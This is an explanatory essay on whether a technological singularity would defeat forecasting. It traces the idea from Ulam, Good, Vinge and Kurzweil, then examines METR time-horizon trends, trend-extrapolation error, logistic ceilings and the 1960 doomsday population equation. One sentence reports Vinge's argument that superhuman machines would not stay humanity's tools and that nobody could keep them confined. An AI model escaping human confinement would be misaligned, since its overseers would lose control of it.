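# Would a technological singularity make the future unpredictable? Accelerating progress, the limits of forecasting and the Great Filter

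## What does it mean to say that a singularity would make the future unpredictable?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so alien that earlier ways of forecasting the future stop working. The idea goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians in the 1950s. Science-fiction writers and futurists took it up from the 1980s onwards, and it now has incompatible meanings. Some of its advocates publish dated forecasts for the whole of this century, while others hold that nobody can forecast anything after minds greater than human ones arrive.

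### Origins of the idea

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit near it. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam reports this in a single sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's. He gives no date or mechanism for the singularity and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

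Ulam also described von Neumann as a forecaster. Von Neumann used his vast knowledge of ancient history to predict events by what Ulam called "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Ulam found most of his guesses about politics before the Second World War, and about military events during it, "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately. It did not, and Ulam suspected that von Neumann had taken too rational a view of history.

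The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

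Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Good's mechanism with the claim about foresight. The earliest citation in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His worry was practical, since a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need to put a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

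Ten years later, Vinge gave the claim its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have to abandon their existing models at the singularity, where "a new reality rules". Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb.

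Vinge stated the claim more strongly at some times than at others. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (archived by Elon University), he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 1998 email debate, collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and added that he enjoyed speculating about what would follow. The economist Robin Hanson tried to pin the concept down and gave up in exasperation. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Hanson had a point, because "completely unknowable" and "less understandable" are claims that would need very different evidence to support them. Vinge kept the milder wording in slides for a 2005 conference, which describe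 what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" (Vinge, 2005).

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wide public in the same year. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He quoted Ulam's sentence as if von Neumann had spoken it, and read into it a law of exponential progress that it does not contain. He thought progress followed a curve that anyone could project, whereas Vinge thought the singularity would block prediction. Kurzweil calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He wrote that history would appear to rupture from the perspective of "unenhanced biological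 humanity".

### Three schools that contradict one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, sorted these views into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, observes that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can therefore predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. This method is called trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it.

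The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes, and Yudkowsky attributed it to Vinge. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones would make the future stranger than any list of new gadgets suggests. In the strong version nobody can predict anything after that point, because foreseeing what a smarter mind will do would take a mind at least as smart. (The inference has a gap, since someone who knows what a mind is trying to achieve may foresee the result without foreseeing the steps.)

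Good's argument gave rise to the intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence before reaching a physical limit, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

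Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. An adherent of the event horizon view will object that the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. An adherent of the intelligence explosion view will object that the curve is too slow, because it reflects the work of human engineers, whose successors will not be human. These two adherents also disagree with each other, because the second predicts that self-improvement will run all the way to superintelligence, and under the strong event horizon claim nobody can predict what happens in that period.

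Anyone who says both that "the singularity" is coming on a known date and that nothing beyond it is knowable is combining claims from rival theories. Vinge did this in a limited way. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had followed a steady curve for decades, and he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He trusted extrapolation up to the singularity but not beyond it. That position is coherent, but it needs an argument for why extrapolation should fail at that point and not earlier or later.

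Researchers now use "intelligence explosion" for rapidly accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three loops that could cause this: better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. In 2005 Vinge called a takeoff hard if it lasted perhaps less than 100 hours and soft if it lasted years. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a later reprint of his essay with added notes, he allowed a few hundred hours for a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, for a soft one.

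As of October 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research behind their successors, but people still direct it, and no laboratory claims to run the whole process without them. Some executives nonetheless apply the word "singularity" to the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity. He described it as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is Kurzweil's sense of the word rather than Vinge's.

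### Four shapes of growth

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve that progress follows. Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor in each period, so its doubling time never changes. Kurzweil illustrated exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. Seven doublings before they fill the lake, they cover less than 1 per cent of it, and the owner leaves for his holiday unconcerned. Logistic growth, also called an S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

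In the table below, all four quantities start at 100 and stand at 110 after one period.

| Period | Linear (add 10) | Exponential (multiply by 1.1) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic (infinite at period 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 159 | 183 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 244 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | 483 | no value |
| 50 | 600 | 11,739 | 958 | no value |

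The hyperbolic column comes from the formula 100 ÷ (1 − t/11), where t is the number of periods. It first doubles after 5.5 periods, then after another 2.75, then after another 1.375, and all the remaining doublings happen before period 11. Period 11 is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. No population or economy can be infinite, so the model must fail by that date and does not describe what will happen then.

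An exponential curve has no date at which it becomes infinite. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" at which the trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. Stretching the vertical axis moves it to the left. A constant doubling time therefore gives no reason to expect forecasting to break down in one decade rather than another. Kurzweil accepted that growth rates would remain finite, and Vinge said in 2005 that nothing need become infinite at a technological singularity. He used the word to mean a place where some regularity is lost. Showing that an equation goes to infinity does not settle whether such a loss will occur in the world.

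The table also shows why early data can rarely distinguish exponential from logistic growth. After five periods the two curves differ by about 1 per cent, which is less than the error in most real measurements, but after fifty they differ by a factor of twelve.

### The date, the path, the outcome, and anything at all

A forecast is best understood as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Vinge's range of dates becomes such a distribution if "surprised" means, say, a one-in-ten chance that the date falls outside the range. On this view, predictability comes in degrees. A wide distribution can be an honest and useful forecast, and narrowing it can make it badly wrong. The future is fully unpredictable only where a forecaster's evidence doesn't improve on the distribution they would have held without it. The forecaster's prediction horizon is the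 date or event beyond which this is true.

A singularity could put at least four different things beyond that horizon.

The date is the simplest thing that could be unpredictable. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2001 and was wrong. Vinge reaffirmed his range in 2003, and as of October 2026 about four years of it remain. We can know exactly what will happen without knowing when. A physicist, for example, cannot say when a particular uranium atom will decay but knows what it will decay into.

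The path to a singularity includes the means, the order of events and the speed. In 1993 Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: individual computers, large computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. In the 1998 debate he ranked the possibilities by likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff from many small connected devices first, and no singularity at all second, because programmers would never master the complexity of software. He called the exercise foolish, but the ranking was a forecast, and someone could be confident in it with no idea of the year.

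The outcome, meaning the state of the world after the transition, matters most to anyone deciding what to do now. Kurzweil was sure that humans and machines would merge until no distinction remained. Vinge thought human extinction possible but could also picture a universe full of benevolent gods. He still predicted part of the outcome, arguing in the same essay that superhuman machines would not be humanity's tools and that nobody could keep them confined.

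The strongest claim is that nobody could predict anything, even coarsely. A probability distribution covers only the outcomes that someone has thought to describe, and the true outcome may not be among them if the gap between the new minds and human ones resembles the gap between a human and a goldfish, a comparison Vinge made in 1998. Hal Finney replied in the same debate that even insects get something right about people. A butterfly that flees from every large animal has a crude model of humans that works for its purposes.

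Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. A long record of missed dates shows that the timing is hard to foresee, but not whether the outcome is. Even if nobody could follow a superior mind's reasoning, people might still be able to predict where it was heading. The following sections test each of the four claims. The record of trend forecasts and growth equations bears mainly on the date. Smarter minds and the speed of takeoff bear on the path and the outcome. The lack of any sign of other civilisations may also bear on both, if some of them once reached the same point.

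## Why do forecasts of exponential trends go wrong?

Steady exponential growth is relatively easy to forecast. A quantity that starts at A₀ and doubles every d days reaches A₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. Its logarithm is linear in t, so on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the trend is a straight line that a forecaster can extend with a ruler. The owner of Kurzweil's lily pond could have predicted the day the pads would fill it if he had counted doublings instead of looking at the covered area.

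In a forecast of an exponential trend, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the predicted level. Growth may also level off at a limit that can't be detected from early data, or its causes may change so that the old rate no longer applies. People who forecast by eye also greatly underestimate growth, even with the figures in front of them.

### One trend with three growth rates

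The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and compares them with human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three doubling times for the longest horizon among current models: about 196 days for a fit starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The table below extends each trend.

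| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth after two years | Growth after four years | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 175 times | 1,176 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 2,300 times | 786 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 294 times | 87,000 times | 534 days |

After two years the highest forecast is 22 times the lowest, and after four years it is about 500 times the lowest. The forecast times to reach six doublings differ by a factor of only 2.2, and that factor is the same for any number of doublings. This is because the doubling time is in the exponent of the formula for the level, whereas the time to reach the nth doubling is n times the doubling time.

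Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's table. Six doublings of that horizon would give about 340 hours, or two months of full-time work. Estimates of when AI will manage two-month tasks range from one and a half to three and a quarter years from now, which is wide but usable for planning. Estimates of how long a task AI will manage in four years vary so much that they are almost useless. The date when AI will reach a given level is therefore far more certain than the level it will reach by a given date, as long as the trend lasts until then. If the trend stops early, AI may never reach that level.

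Each of these doubling times describes a different stretch of history, so choosing between them means judging whether growth has really sped up. Even a single fit allows a wide range of forecasts. METR's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which correspond to 113-fold and 23-fold growth over two years.

Part of the uncertainty comes from how progress is measured. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 57 and 35 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

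ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined another weak point, the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would leave the slope of the trend unchanged but, at a doubling time of 131 days, would move every forecast date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope.

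A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, which suggests that the best models crossed most of that flat range between March 2023 and December 2024. Some of the growth in those years was probably easy to achieve.

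### The end of METR's scale

To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that the newest models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people actually took on just 5 of these. It estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee reported that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published a month after the model's release, reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but hardly changed those of older models.

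In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Reliable measurement stopped at 16 hours because METR had run out of suitable tasks, not because the trend had levelled off.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff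 asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the curve correctly and still be wrong about what matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this complaint about METR's chart. He compares it with OpenAI's figures for the tasks its own staff give to AI, and finds that at 80 per cent reliability the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart suggests. Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, and four months is a short record. But he is right that computers can mark the tasks in most benchmarks, whereas much research work can't be marked this way.

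Rates also differ between kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers several other benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

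### How errors accumulate

METR's record is too short to test many old forecasts against later results. Cost records for older technologies allow many more tests. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used these records to work out how quickly a forecast should become less reliable.

The usual way to fit Moore's law draws a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treats each year's departure from the line as noise that soon passes. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that cost follows a random walk with drift:

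y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. The shocks do not fade. If a shortage pushes the cost up this year, next year's change starts from the higher figure. Suppose the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes. The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is then

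K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket represents the future shocks, one for each year. The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the true drift. The drift is estimated by averaging m noisy changes, so the estimate has variance K²/m. The same error repeats in every year of the forecast, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of τ. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, the error in the slope contributes more than the future shocks. On this model, METR's trend since 2023 reaches that point about three years out.

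Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year in natural logarithms (about 39 per cent), with K = 0.24. The table applies the formula to these figures for a forecaster with twenty years of data. It leaves out a correction for having to estimate K as well, but that correction is small for a record of that length.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error in the cost | Same error as a delay or advance |
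|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 2.5 | 1.9 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 4.6 | 3.0 years |
| 40 | 485 million-fold | factor of 14 | 5.3 years |

In a forecast twenty years ahead, the cost is uncertain by a factor of almost five in either direction, but the forecaster would typically be only three years off about when it reaches a given price. The error in cost is large, but small compared with the expected change.

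Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from memory chips to beer, by hindcasting: they made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and compared them with what followed. Normally using m = 5, they had 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than twenty years ahead. The basic model did surprisingly well. It fitted better once they allowed a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next, and after rescaling by the formula, the errors for very different technologies and horizons followed a single distribution. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

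The test has a flaw when applied to a new technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which technologies would later fail to improve. The result therefore supports the claim that trends persist only for technologies that turned out to get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was, which is discouraging for forecasts about AI.

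Béla Nagy and colleagues had compared several forecasting rules on very similar data in 2013. Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, performed best. Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time, came close behind. In their abstract, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, they concluded that technological progress is forecastable, with the square root of the logarithmic error growing by about 2.5 per cent for each extra year ahead. Farmer and Lafond call the two laws roughly tied. They also object that Nagy's group treated shocks as temporary noise, which made its short-term forecasts less accurate.

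Trusting a forecast because both laws agree on it gives little protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's work, found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Production usually grows exponentially over time, so a forecast based on units produced is nearly the same as one based on years elapsed. The two would differ if production suddenly surged or stalled, which is when a second forecast would be useful.

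### Ceilings that early data cannot show

A random walk with drift has no upper limit, but most real growth does. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets the logistic curve by subtracting a small term from the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/C

A is the growing quantity, k is the growth rate it would have without a limit, and C is the ceiling. Dividing both sides by A gives the actual growth rate, k(1 − A/C). When A reaches 5 per cent of the ceiling, the rate is 0.95k, only 5 per cent below a pure exponential's.

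No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect so small a difference. METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or about 20 per cent either way. If a trend would double every 131 days without a limit, its doubling time would lengthen to about 161 days only when it reached 19 per cent of its ceiling. A ceiling about five times the present level could therefore easily go undetected.

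The slowdown is quick once it becomes visible. The logistic equation implies that the ratio of A to the distance left to the ceiling, A/(C − A), grows exponentially at rate k throughout. This ratio rises from 1/19 at 5 per cent of the ceiling to 1 at the halfway mark, a 19-fold increase that takes about 4.25 doubling times. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is about eighteen months. A forecaster who had extended the original exponential would by then expect 95 per cent of the ceiling, but the true figure would be 50 per cent. After another eighteen months the true figure would be 95 per cent, and the forecast would be 19 times too high.

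Forecasters therefore can't work out the height of a ceiling from the early part of a curve. They need other evidence, such as the size of the pond or the physics of the device. The same limit applies to sceptics. They are right that all physical exponentials end, but that doesn't establish when. Ord notes that if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model that ignores it can be accurate over an enormous range. In 2025, METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is consistent with a distant ceiling but equally consistent with one five times higher than the current level.

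### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's answer to the ceiling problem is that one technology's limit does not apply to the next. He set out his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded it in a 2001 essay. The law holds that change in evolutionary systems, among which he counts both life and technology, tends to speed up exponentially. When a technology approaches its limit, he argues, pressure grows to find a replacement, and a new S-curve begins. His main example is computing, where electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while calculations per second per dollar kept climbing. He also claimed that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially, which would make overall growth faster than exponential.

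A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential, but only if each new technology raises the ceiling by about the same factor as the one before and arrives after about the same interval. If replacements come late, the overall curve flattens even if every one of them succeeds. The law is therefore a claim about when future inventions will arrive, and past curves support it only if inventors keep finding replacements at the old pace.

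Computing has improved exponentially for a long time, and Farmer and Lafond note that over spans much longer than fifty years its improvement looks faster than exponential. But Kurzweil's law fits technology in general poorly. Farmer and Lafond report that coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, and that nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive since its early years. Anyone applying Kurzweil's law therefore needs a way to tell in advance which technologies will improve like computers.

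Another weakness, in Kurzweil's wider evidence, is the choice of milestones. He plotted events from the origin of life to the personal computer on logarithmic axes, with time before the present along the bottom and the gap until the next milestone up the side. The points fell near a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers complained that the choice of events was arbitrary, since Kurzweil had lumped older developments together and listed recent ones separately. Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and got a similar line.

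That reply addresses the charge that he picked the events himself, but other authors also remember more of the recent past than of the distant past, so their lists will have the same bias. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the writer Kevin Kelly added that the chart's design makes the line converge on the present. Someone who drew it in an earlier century would have found the milestones becoming more frequent towards their own time.

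Similar lists of milestones can lead to opposite forecasts. In *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen such lists. He preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline from then on. Another author used much the same data to predict a singularity around 2045.

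### When the cause of the growth changes

A trend can also end by getting steeper. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four measures of AI progress, several of which sped up around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem in steps before answering, largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success when the model attempted a task. A forecaster who had fitted a line to the years before 2024 would have measured the old method's growth rate accurately but forecast too little progress. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

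This affects which of METR's doubling times to use. If reinforcement learning permanently raised the rate of progress, the 89-day figure is the best guide. But it may have given only a one-off boost as companies increased their spending on it from almost nothing. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the second view. It estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing power and can no longer expand so quickly. Extending the trend line cannot show which view is right, because the two views differ on why growth sped up.

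By November 2026 there was evidence of another cause, AI speeding up AI research. METR had investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were accelerating the company's own research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Its investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. Mowshowitz adds that, based on the released models alone, someone could still argue that there was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a lasting change rests on models that Anthropic has kept in-house.

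Farmer and Lafond's reassurance about broken trends is of limited help here. Their forecast errors include the breaks that happened among 53 technologies, but few of those technologies did any of the research behind their own successors. Computers come closest, because engineers use them to design better chips.

### Why people underestimate exponential growth

People who forecast by intuition make a larger and more consistent mistake than those who calculate. For *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked volunteers to continue a series of numbers or a graph. One series gave a pollution index for five successive years as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the volunteers had to estimate its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Most estimates in such tasks were far too low,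 and it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to be below a tenth of the correct value. The faster the growth, the worse the underestimate. Volunteers did no better if they had been told about exponential growth beforehand or had everyday experience of growing quantities.

Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in 1978 that giving people more data points did not improve their answers either. People also underestimate exponential growth outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that American households that misjudged compound interest more severely tended to borrow more and save less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans perceived the growth in COVID-19 cases as roughly linear. Participants did better when the researchers told them to avoid this mistake, so the bias may be easier to correct than Wagenaar and Sagaria thought.

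Rapid progress can surprise experts too. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. About a month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. Relying on intuition may have caused the error, but a careful extrapolation using an outdated growth rate would have produced the same one.

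## What happened to the population curve that was due to reach infinity on 13 November 2026?

A hyperbola fitted to past data reaches infinity on a particular date, so the equation must fail by then. The best-known case is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has now passed, and there are about 8.3 billion people.

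The equation predicted population well for over thirty years before it failed. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that its projections were better than most demographers' throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

### How the equation works

The physicist Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot started from the equation for exponential growth, in which a population of N people grows by aN per year, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this produces an S-curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow this curve quite closely.

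For humans the three supposed the opposite. People can communicate, so a larger population might cooperate more effectively against hunger, disease and other hazards, and a would then rise with N. In the simplest version a is proportional to N, so a = kN and

dN/dt = kN²

Dividing by N² and integrating gives 1/N = k(T − t), where T is a constant. One divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero at date T. Rearranged, the equation is

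N = 1 / (k(T − t))

which is a hyperbola that goes to infinity at T. The population doubles each time the remaining period, T − t, halves. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. (The 1960 paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

Von Foerster and his students let the data decide how strongly growth depended on numbers. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this curve fitted best:

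N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power of 0.99 corresponds to dN/dt = kN^p with a growth exponent p of 2.01, almost exactly the simple case above. Growth is exponential when p is 1 and hyperbolic when p is greater than 1. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster chose 13 November, his 115th birthday.

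### The curve and the census

The table compares the fitted curve with the recorded population. The figures for 1927, 1974 and 2022 are milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the others are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Curve compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|
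| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 6% too low |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | about right |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 times too high |

For most of this period the real population was ahead of the doomsday schedule. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, which had published the forecast: "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday. MacEachern writes that the forecast began to fail around 1993. The two accounts roughly agree, because the curve overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s.

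The close match in 1994 was misleading. The equation's figure for total population was at its most accurate then, but its growth rate was already about twice the actual rate. On the fitted curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, which gives 3 per cent for 1994. The actual rate was about 1.5 per cent. The error took so long to show in the totals because the population had first grown faster than the curve and then more slowly.

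The slowdown appeared earlier in the growth rate, which the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it at the time. He said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Doubling times also show the slowdown. The population took about 127 years to go from one billion to two, then 47 years to reach four billion. On a hyperbola, the next doubling would have taken about half as long, or 24 years, but it took 48.

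### Why the fit could not reveal the break

Population growth can speed up because people have more children or because fewer people die, and population totals look the same either way. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, attributes the rapid growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. Death rates cannot fall below zero, so once most children survived, falling mortality could add little more acceleration.

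Ediev adds that biological limits on fertility ruled out hyperbolic growth in the long run. The highest national birth rates on record are a little over 50 a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody died, a population could grow by only about 5 per cent a year. Growth on the fitted curve passes 5 per cent a year in 2007 and 14 per cent in 2020. With this rough calculation, a demographer in 1960 could have shown that the equation would fail by about 2007 at the latest, without knowing when birth rates would fall.

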